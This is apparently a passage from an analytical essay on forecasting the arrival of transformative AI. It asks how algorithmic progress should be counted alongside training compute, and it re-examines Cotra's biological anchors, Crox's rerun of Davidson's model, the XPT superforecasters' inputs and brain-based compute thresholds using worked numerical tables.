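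A limit on the size of training runs would also affect scale-dependent gains and gains from research compute differently. If A grows because runs get larger, the limit stops that growth at once. If A grows because researchers have more compute for experiments, a company under the limit can keep buying chips for small experiments, and A will keep growing.

### The exchange over whether compute already covers software

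If algorithmic gains result from growth in compute, a forecaster might conclude that the compute trend already includes them and that adding a separate A would count them twice. The comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* contain the points needed to make this argument.

Carl Shulman defended the focus on hardware in Cotra's report. He wrote that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. He also argued that hardware growth explained more of the progress, especially if it is credited with the software gains it made possible. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to develop algorithms that only work well with a lot of it. He thought a forecast should ideally use compute, labour and time, with most of the effort going into compute, and he didn't propose leaving software out.

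Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, replied that labour determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are. Even a constant number of researchers will produce better algorithms every year. Slow growth in labour is therefore no reason to treat algorithms as constant, and forecasters still have to predict when compute and algorithms together will be enough.

Shulman agreed that if labour and compute had grown in perfect step, their history couldn't show which mattered more. He relied instead on experiments that run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had commissioned one for chess and posted the results further down the thread. With modern algorithms, an entrant could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner, Fritz. Modern hardware would have cut the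 cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, software accounted for at most about a third of the gain. But the old program could hardly have reached the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware, so software mattered far more by that measure.

Kosoy had made a similar objection. She doubted that any reasonable amount of extra compute would let the search methods of older chess programs match AlphaGo, or let a chatbot like the 1960s program ELIZA compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range. He argued that old and new algorithms perform about equally well within the old one's range, but the new one keeps improving after the old one levels off. He therefore credited hardware with most of the progress, even though the new algorithms made the extra hardware useful.

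Gundlach and colleagues' experiments partly support Xu. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is fairly small at 10^15 FLOP and grows with compute. But a forecast that leaves out this advantage will overestimate the compute required, whether one credits the people who invented the Transformer or the chips that made it valuable.

Kosoy also asked why performance should keep the same relation to compute when researchers replace an algorithm with a very different one. She thought Xu's account might justify biological figures as upper bounds, but not Cotra's neural-network anchors, because the successors to the algorithms of 2020 might need a completely different amount of compute.

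### When a separate term counts progress twice

Whether A counts the same progress twice depends on where the threshold comes from.

Suppose first that a forecaster extends the trend of past models' capability against physical compute. The slope of that trend already includes the effect of better algorithms. Suppose also that a capability would need a million times more compute than today's largest run if methods stayed the same. If compute has been growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, she will read off her trend line that the capability needs only about 2,200 times more physical compute. At 4x a year this takes 5.6 years, which is correct. If she then adds a separate term A for algorithmic progress, growing 3x a year, she gets 3.1 years because she has counted the same progress twice.

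The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues is a forecast of this kind. It has no separate term for algorithms and doesn't need one.

Now suppose that she takes the same million-fold gap from the computation of a brain, after correcting for the inefficiency of current methods. No past trend went into this number, so it contains no algorithmic progress. If she leaves A out, she will predict 10 years instead of 5.6. It makes no difference that the gains come from growth in compute. If A is proportional to C^s, the crossing condition becomes

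C^(1+s) ≥ R,

with C and R measured relative to today's largest run. A no longer appears in the formula, but its effect does, in the exponent. Leaving A out sets s to zero. At 4x a year for compute and 3x for algorithms, s is about 0.79.

A slowdown in compute growth also causes problems for the forecaster who fitted a trend. The table shows how long the million-fold gap takes to close both if compute keeps growing 4x a year and if its growth falls to 2x a year right after she makes her forecast.

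| | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute slows to 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wait, if algorithms improve 3x a year regardless of compute | 5.6 years | 7.7 years |
| Actual wait, if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute | 5.6 years | 11.1 years |
| Forecast from the trend of capability against compute | 5.6 years | 11.1 years |
| Forecast from a fixed threshold with A = 1 | 10 years | 20 years |

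As long as both trends continue, the fitted line gives the right date whatever drives algorithmic progress. If growth in compute slows, the date is right only if algorithmic progress slows in proportion. If algorithms keep improving independently of compute, the date is 3.4 years too late. If algorithms improve independently and growth in compute speeds up instead, the date is too early.

The forecaster with the fixed threshold predicts too late a date in every case. If she adds an A that grows 3x a year regardless of compute, she gets 7.7 years after the slowdown, which could be 3.4 years too early. She can get an intermediate estimate by letting part of A's growth depend on compute. If half of that growth does, measured on a logarithmic scale, A grows about 2.3x a year after the slowdown and the gap closes in about nine years. Nobody has measured this share for current systems, so a forecast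 that includes a slowdown in compute should give a range for the share as well as for the rate of algorithmic progress.

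## How much the choice moves the predicted date, and how past forecasts fared

Suppose the largest training run in 2020 was 12 orders of magnitude too small for transformative AI, and physical compute grows 3.6x a year. The table shows how many years effective compute would take to close this gap or one of three smaller ones.

| Algorithmic progress | 12 orders of magnitude | 6 orders | 3 orders | 1 order |
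|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (A = 1) | 21.6 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.3x a year | 17.9 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3x a year | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 10x a year | 7.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The gap of 12 orders of magnitude is only an illustration. Starting from GPT-3's training compute, it leads to about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, ten times Cotra's medium-horizon median. The calculation also assumes constant growth rates, which is unrealistic over twenty years.

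Leaving out algorithmic progress of 3x a year delays the predicted date by ten years if the compute gap is 12 orders of magnitude, but by only ten months if it is one order of magnitude. Forecasters can therefore ignore algorithmic progress without much harm if they expect the next generation of models to be enough, but not if they think the system is far away.

How far leaving out algorithmic progress delays the predicted date also depends on how fast physical compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x, the largest gap takes 17.2 years to close without algorithmic progress and 10.2 years with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, so leaving it out delays the predicted date by seven years instead of ten.

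A slowdown in compute growth has the opposite effect. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips. If a third of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, disappears seven years into the forecast, the wait without algorithmic progress rises from 21.6 to 28.9 years. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the wait rises only from 11.6 to 12.6 years, provided that research on algorithms doesn't slow down as well. Leaving out algorithmic progress then makes the predicted date 16 years later.

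Because A is also uncertain for past years, knowing the size of today's training runs isn't enough to tell how far there is to go. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is a little under 10^27. That is about 3,000 times GPT-3's training compute after a little over six years, or roughly 3.6x a year. Growth in physical compute has closed about 3.5 of the 12 orders of magnitude. If methods didn't improve at all over the same period, more than eight orders remain. If they improved 3x a year, 5.5 remain, and if they improved 10x a year, only about two do.

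### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Astral Codex Ten compares the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's later estimates. The older forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6x a year in total, including about 1.3x from algorithms. Epoch AI's figures give a total of 10.7x, combining 3.6x from physical compute and 3.0x from algorithms. The 3.6x in the older forecasts includes algorithmic progress, so it isn't comparable with Epoch AI's 3.6x for physical compute.

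In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's inputs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central date moved from 2043 to 2030 because effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x. Crox's own numbers differ slightly. He reports growth rising from about 2.5x to about 12x a year, and his original date is 2040, which the interactive version of the model gave for full automation of the economy.

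More importantly, faster growth was only one of his two changes. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, measured with the methods of 2022. The effects were:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of the dates from three scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. The scenarios make different assumptions about present capabilities and future slowdowns.

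The faster growth alone thus brings the date forward by five or six years, and part of that comes from physical compute. The lower requirement brings it forward by eight years but has weaker support. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research (with a range of 1% to 10%), and admitted that this was hard to ground in data. He placed those systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP and used Davidson's estimate of the distance from slight to full automation to calculate the requirement for full automation.

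The rate of algorithmic progress affects this step too. To place one of the systems, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, on the scale, Crox multiplied its physical training compute by 3 for each year since 2022. A faster rate would give the same system more effective compute without making it more capable, so the requirement for full automation would be higher. This would offset some of the faster growth afterwards.

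Once the requirement is this low, moderate changes in the rate of algorithmic progress hardly matter. Going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32 is an increase of 5.3 orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows 4x a year, that takes 4.9 years with algorithms improving 3x a year, 5.6 years at 2.25x, and 7.4 years at 1.3x. Crox likewise found that only a return to something like Davidson's original rate made a large difference.

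### How much of Cotra's error came from algorithms

Astral Codex Ten blames Cotra's late date mainly on her estimate of algorithmic progress, and argues that correcting it alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. We can check this roughly by assuming constant growth rates. Dividing the older forecasts' total growth of 3.6x a year by 1.3x for algorithmic progress leaves 2.8x for physical compute. Crox's lower total of 2.5x leaves 1.9x, which matches Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets after 2025. The table shows how many years it takes to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude from each starting point.

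| Inputs corrected to Epoch AI's figures | Older total of 3.6x a year | Older total of 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| Physical compute only | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| Both | 11.6 | 11.6 |

In the first column, correcting algorithms removes 8.5 of the ten years of error, so the diagnosis is right. In the second column, correcting algorithms alone removes 14.4 years and correcting compute alone removes 12.3, so algorithms still matter more, but only slightly.

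Part of the error came from Cotra's decision to assume slower algorithmic progress than the 1.7x a year that Hernandez and Brown had measured. If physical compute grows 2.8x a year, the gap closes in 21.6 years at her rate, 18 at the measured rate, and 13.1 if algorithmic progress is 3x a year. Her adjustment accounts for about two-fifths of the error from algorithms, and the rest comes from using image classifiers as the guide.

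Astral Codex Ten also argues that Cotra's choice of anchors did little harm, because her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The post-mortem acknowledges that the anchors may have averaged out well by luck. When effective compute grows 10.7x a year, an anchor that is wrong by one order of magnitude moves the predicted date by only about a year. But a larger error could move it much further, since Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. That gap amounts to nearly seven years at the same growth rate and more than twelve at 3.6x a year.

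The post-mortem is also weak because it compares one forecast with other forecasts. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Cotra's median of about 2050 looks wrong because most people who use similar methods now expect an earlier date. If progress stalls, her date could still be more accurate than theirs. Her inputs are easier to judge, because several years of data now exist for them.

### What the XPT forecasters' inputs do to Cotra's model

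A second group of forecasters estimated some of the same inputs in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's compute requirements.

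| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time, price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time, spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time, algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Probability that the compute is affordable** | | |
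| by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, yet their inputs move the median date forty years later. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to spending and the price of compute, with spending the largest cause. The superforecasters' median ranges from about 2065 with their most aggressive inputs to after 2100 with their most conservative.

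When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to allow for slower algorithmic progress on general tasks, the results hardly changed. This appears to contradict the finding that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the error in Cotra's forecast. Algorithms also supply more than half of the growth in effective compute on the superforecasters' inputs, since they improve about 1.5x a year while physical compute grows only about 1.3x. If both trends simply continued, leaving algorithms out would make every predicted wait 2.7 times as long.

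Cotra's limits on total progress probably explain this, assuming they stayed in the spreadsheet. With a halving time of 1.6 years, methods reach a thousandfold improvement in 16 years. With a halving time of three years, they get there in 30 years, still long before 2090. A forecast with a late median therefore depends on the limit and hardly at all on the speed. Crox's dates are early enough that a limit of that size would not stop progress for most of the period, so the speed matters.

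The superforecasters' question about algorithms was also much narrower than Cotra's, covering only the efficiency of training image classifiers, and only up to 2030. Even so, both halving times look long compared with the nine months that Epoch AI estimated for image classifiers in December 2022.

Multiplying the superforecasters' median forecasts for FLOP per dollar and the cost of the largest training run gives a largest run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Leading models had passed 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Hadshar noted that the forecast for the cost of the largest run was already too low in 2023, within about a year of the tournament.

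Cotra's numbers imply about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, nearly eight times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of. However, they include her 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar, which she had raised because new chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and chips ran at about half of their peak speed instead of a third. Undoing these revisions gives roughly 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so her original forecast of physical compute for 2025 was about right. But her rate of algorithmic progress was far too low if methods improved 3x a year over the same period. This is better evidence against that rate than any comparison of dates, although the 3x is an uncertain estimate.

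### The XPT forecasters' stated beliefs

The superforecasters did not believe the dates their own inputs produce. With those inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.75%, about nine times lower.

Some of this gap is justified. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and being able to afford a training run doesn't guarantee such growth. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13%, to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparably profound effect. Hadshar also thought they probably didn't accept Cotra's compute requirements or her model's other assumptions.

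Their answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. About 26% put the probability of AGI by 2070 at one half or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

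So the exercise is weak evidence of what the superforecasters thought of AI. It shows, though, that a person can supply every growth rate in a compute-based model and still reject its conclusion, usually because of R. A better value for A changes very little for someone who thinks the requirement is vastly higher than Cotra's estimates, or that compute isn't what AI lacks.

### Brain-based thresholds and actual training runs

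Developers have now trained models with enough compute to meet several brain-based thresholds. Carey based his thresholds on estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to him, preferred lower estimates of the brain's useful computation, such as Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s. Eighteen years at that rate is roughly 10^25 FLOP, and 300 years is roughly 10^26. The table compares these thresholds with the largest known training runs.

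| Threshold | FLOP | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood at Moravec's rate | 2 × 10^22 | by 2017 (AlphaGo Zero) |
| Cotra's lifetime figure, uncorrected | 10^24 | by 2022 (PaLM) |
| Childhood at Kurzweil's rate | 10^25 | by March 2023 |
| 300 years at Kurzweil's rate | 10^26 | by February 2025 (Grok-3) |
| Childhood at Carey's median rate | 6 × 10^26 | in 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, if the New York Times figure is right) |
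| Cotra's lifetime anchor, corrected for 2020 methods | 10^27 | nearly reached |
| 300 years at Carey's median rate | 10^28 | not yet |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 10^31 | not yet |

These are estimates by outsiders, and a company may have trained a larger model without saying so. The most secure comparison is with Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half of Cotra's corrected lifetime anchor, slightly below Carey's median, and about 30,000 times the figure based on Moravec.

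Developers passed the Moravec figure and Cotra's uncorrected lifetime figure years ago without producing transformative AI, so applying the offset argument to either figure would have given a date that was too early.

Carey's median looks far more successful, although compute grew towards it more slowly than in the trend he used. He calculated that the largest experiments would reach this milestone within three and a half years, by about the end of 2021, if their compute kept doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly 11x a year. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compute grew about 2.8x a year. Carey had warned that the trend would soon become unaffordable, and he did not forecast that AGI would arrive when a run reached the milestone. Anyone who combined his milestone with the 2018 trend would have been about four years too early even about the compute.

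Cotra's corrected figure for the lifetime anchor, 10^27 FLOP, assumes the methods of 2020. If algorithms improved 3x a year and physical compute grew 3.6x a year, a developer starting from GPT-3 would have reached the equivalent of that figure by late 2023. Her 100x limit on algorithmic progress for this anchor doesn't affect that date, because methods would have improved only about 40-fold by then. The anchor therefore implies that a transformative model should have arrived three years ago. The figure does match the physical compute of the largest runs of 2026, but that comparison wrongly leaves out algorithmic progress since 2020.

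### The offset argument and the dispute over AGI

Carey's median is the fairest available test of the offset argument because it includes no correction for the inefficiency of real algorithms. If the argument is right, a training run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, using the methods available at the time, should have been roughly enough to produce AI that can learn what an eighteen-year-old can do. Developers reached that size in 2025 or 2026. Experts disagree about whether such AI exists or is close, so it is unclear whether the prediction came true.

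*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that compute-based models and prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those answers are too old to be a good guide to what researchers believe in late 2026, but the gap between the medians shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues concluded that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

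If AGI is already here or will come within months, the record supports the offset argument, because methods had become about as efficient as Carey's simulated brain by the time the compute was affordable. If AGI arrives in 2028, the predicted date is off by only two years, but effective compute will grow more than a hundredfold in that time if it keeps growing 10.7x a year. The methods of 2026 would then need over 100 times Carey's threshold. If AGI arrives in 2030, the factor is about 13,000. A forecast can therefore come within a few years of the right date even when the inefficiency and the progress were far from cancelling out.

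Current capabilities don't settle which of these people is right. *On AI and Compute* explains why with a simple equation in which capability is compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. When OpenAI reported in 2018 that the largest experiments used far more compute than most people had realised, readers could conclude either that AI was more capable than it seemed or that its algorithms were worse. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that the algorithms were worse. The choice depends on how precisely one can observe capability. By one rough comparison in the essay, DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero had about as much compute as a blackbird. A commenter replied that blackbirds were vastly more impressive, because they act in the real world and can't practise on millions of games. People now disagree in the same way about models with as much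 compute as a human childhood.

Its author expected somebody to train a model at the 18-year milestone within five years, even if compute growth slowed. He thought developers would then have more than enough hardware and be "left waiting on algorithmic advances". The first prediction came true by March 2023. The second is consistent with AGI not having arrived by 2026, but it would be consistent with almost any other arrival date, because the essay doesn't say how long the wait should last. Someone who holds this view needs an estimate of algorithmic progress much more than an estimate of compute.

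The size of a run is also a poor guide to which system is best. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although its developer had pre-trained it on more data than any other model. Some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had made. If so, the developer with the largest C did not have the highest A, and the first run above a threshold is weak evidence of what the best methods could do with the same compute.

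### Why one accurate date proves little

Suppose everyone agreed that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. We would then know only how much compute 2026 methods needed, about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods had improved 3x a year since 2020, or about a thousandfold, 2020 methods would have needed about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. That requirement is the product of the brain's computation, B, and the inefficiency of 2020 methods, L, and we couldn't work out either one from the arrival date alone.

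| Estimate of the brain's lifetime computation (B) | L in 2020 | Inefficiency left in 2026 (L / A) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 10^24 FLOP | 900,000 | 900 |
| Carey's median, 6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, 10^30 | 0.9 | about 0.001 |

Every row predicts the same arrival date. In the middle row, inefficiency and progress cancel almost perfectly. In the first row they fail to cancel by a factor of 900, and in the last AI is about a thousand times more efficient than the brain. A forecaster who used Carey's figure and left out algorithmic progress would get the right date in all three worlds, but she would be right for the reason she gave only in the middle one. In the other two, her wrong estimate of the brain's computation would hide her mistake about algorithms.

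Errors do cancel like this in practice. Cotra's original forecast of physical compute for 2025 was about right, but she later decided that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and she lowered the probability of a $1 billion run by 2025. Her total was about right because her estimate of computation per dollar was too low and her spending estimate was probably too high, so it doesn't show that her budget forecast was sound.

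Choosing the threshold after the event makes a match even less informative. Published brain-based figures run from 2 × 10^22 FLOP to 10^31 and beyond, and few neighbouring figures are more than two orders of magnitude apart. If AGI arrives while the largest run is within that range, somebody will be able to point to a threshold within about a factor of ten of it. Any assessment of these figures should also count the ones that missed, including Moravec's.

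Even a forecast fixed in advance is modest evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that algorithmic progress and inefficiency cancel. If they do, she gives the uncorrected date an 80% chance of being right to within three years. If they don't, other errors might still produce a date that accurate 30% of the time. One accurate date then raises her confidence in the cancellation from 20% to 40%, so she should still think the omission was probably a mistake.

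More cases would help, but AGI can arrive only once, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. A forecaster could instead apply the same rule to abilities AI already has. She would estimate how much computation an animal or a part of the brain uses to learn a task, predict a date without counting algorithmic progress, and compare that date with the year AI first matched that performance. If the rule gave the right dates for vision, speech and movement, using estimates of the brain's computation made beforehand, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Measuring L and A separately for each task would then show whether the two had cancelled out or some other error had produced the right date.
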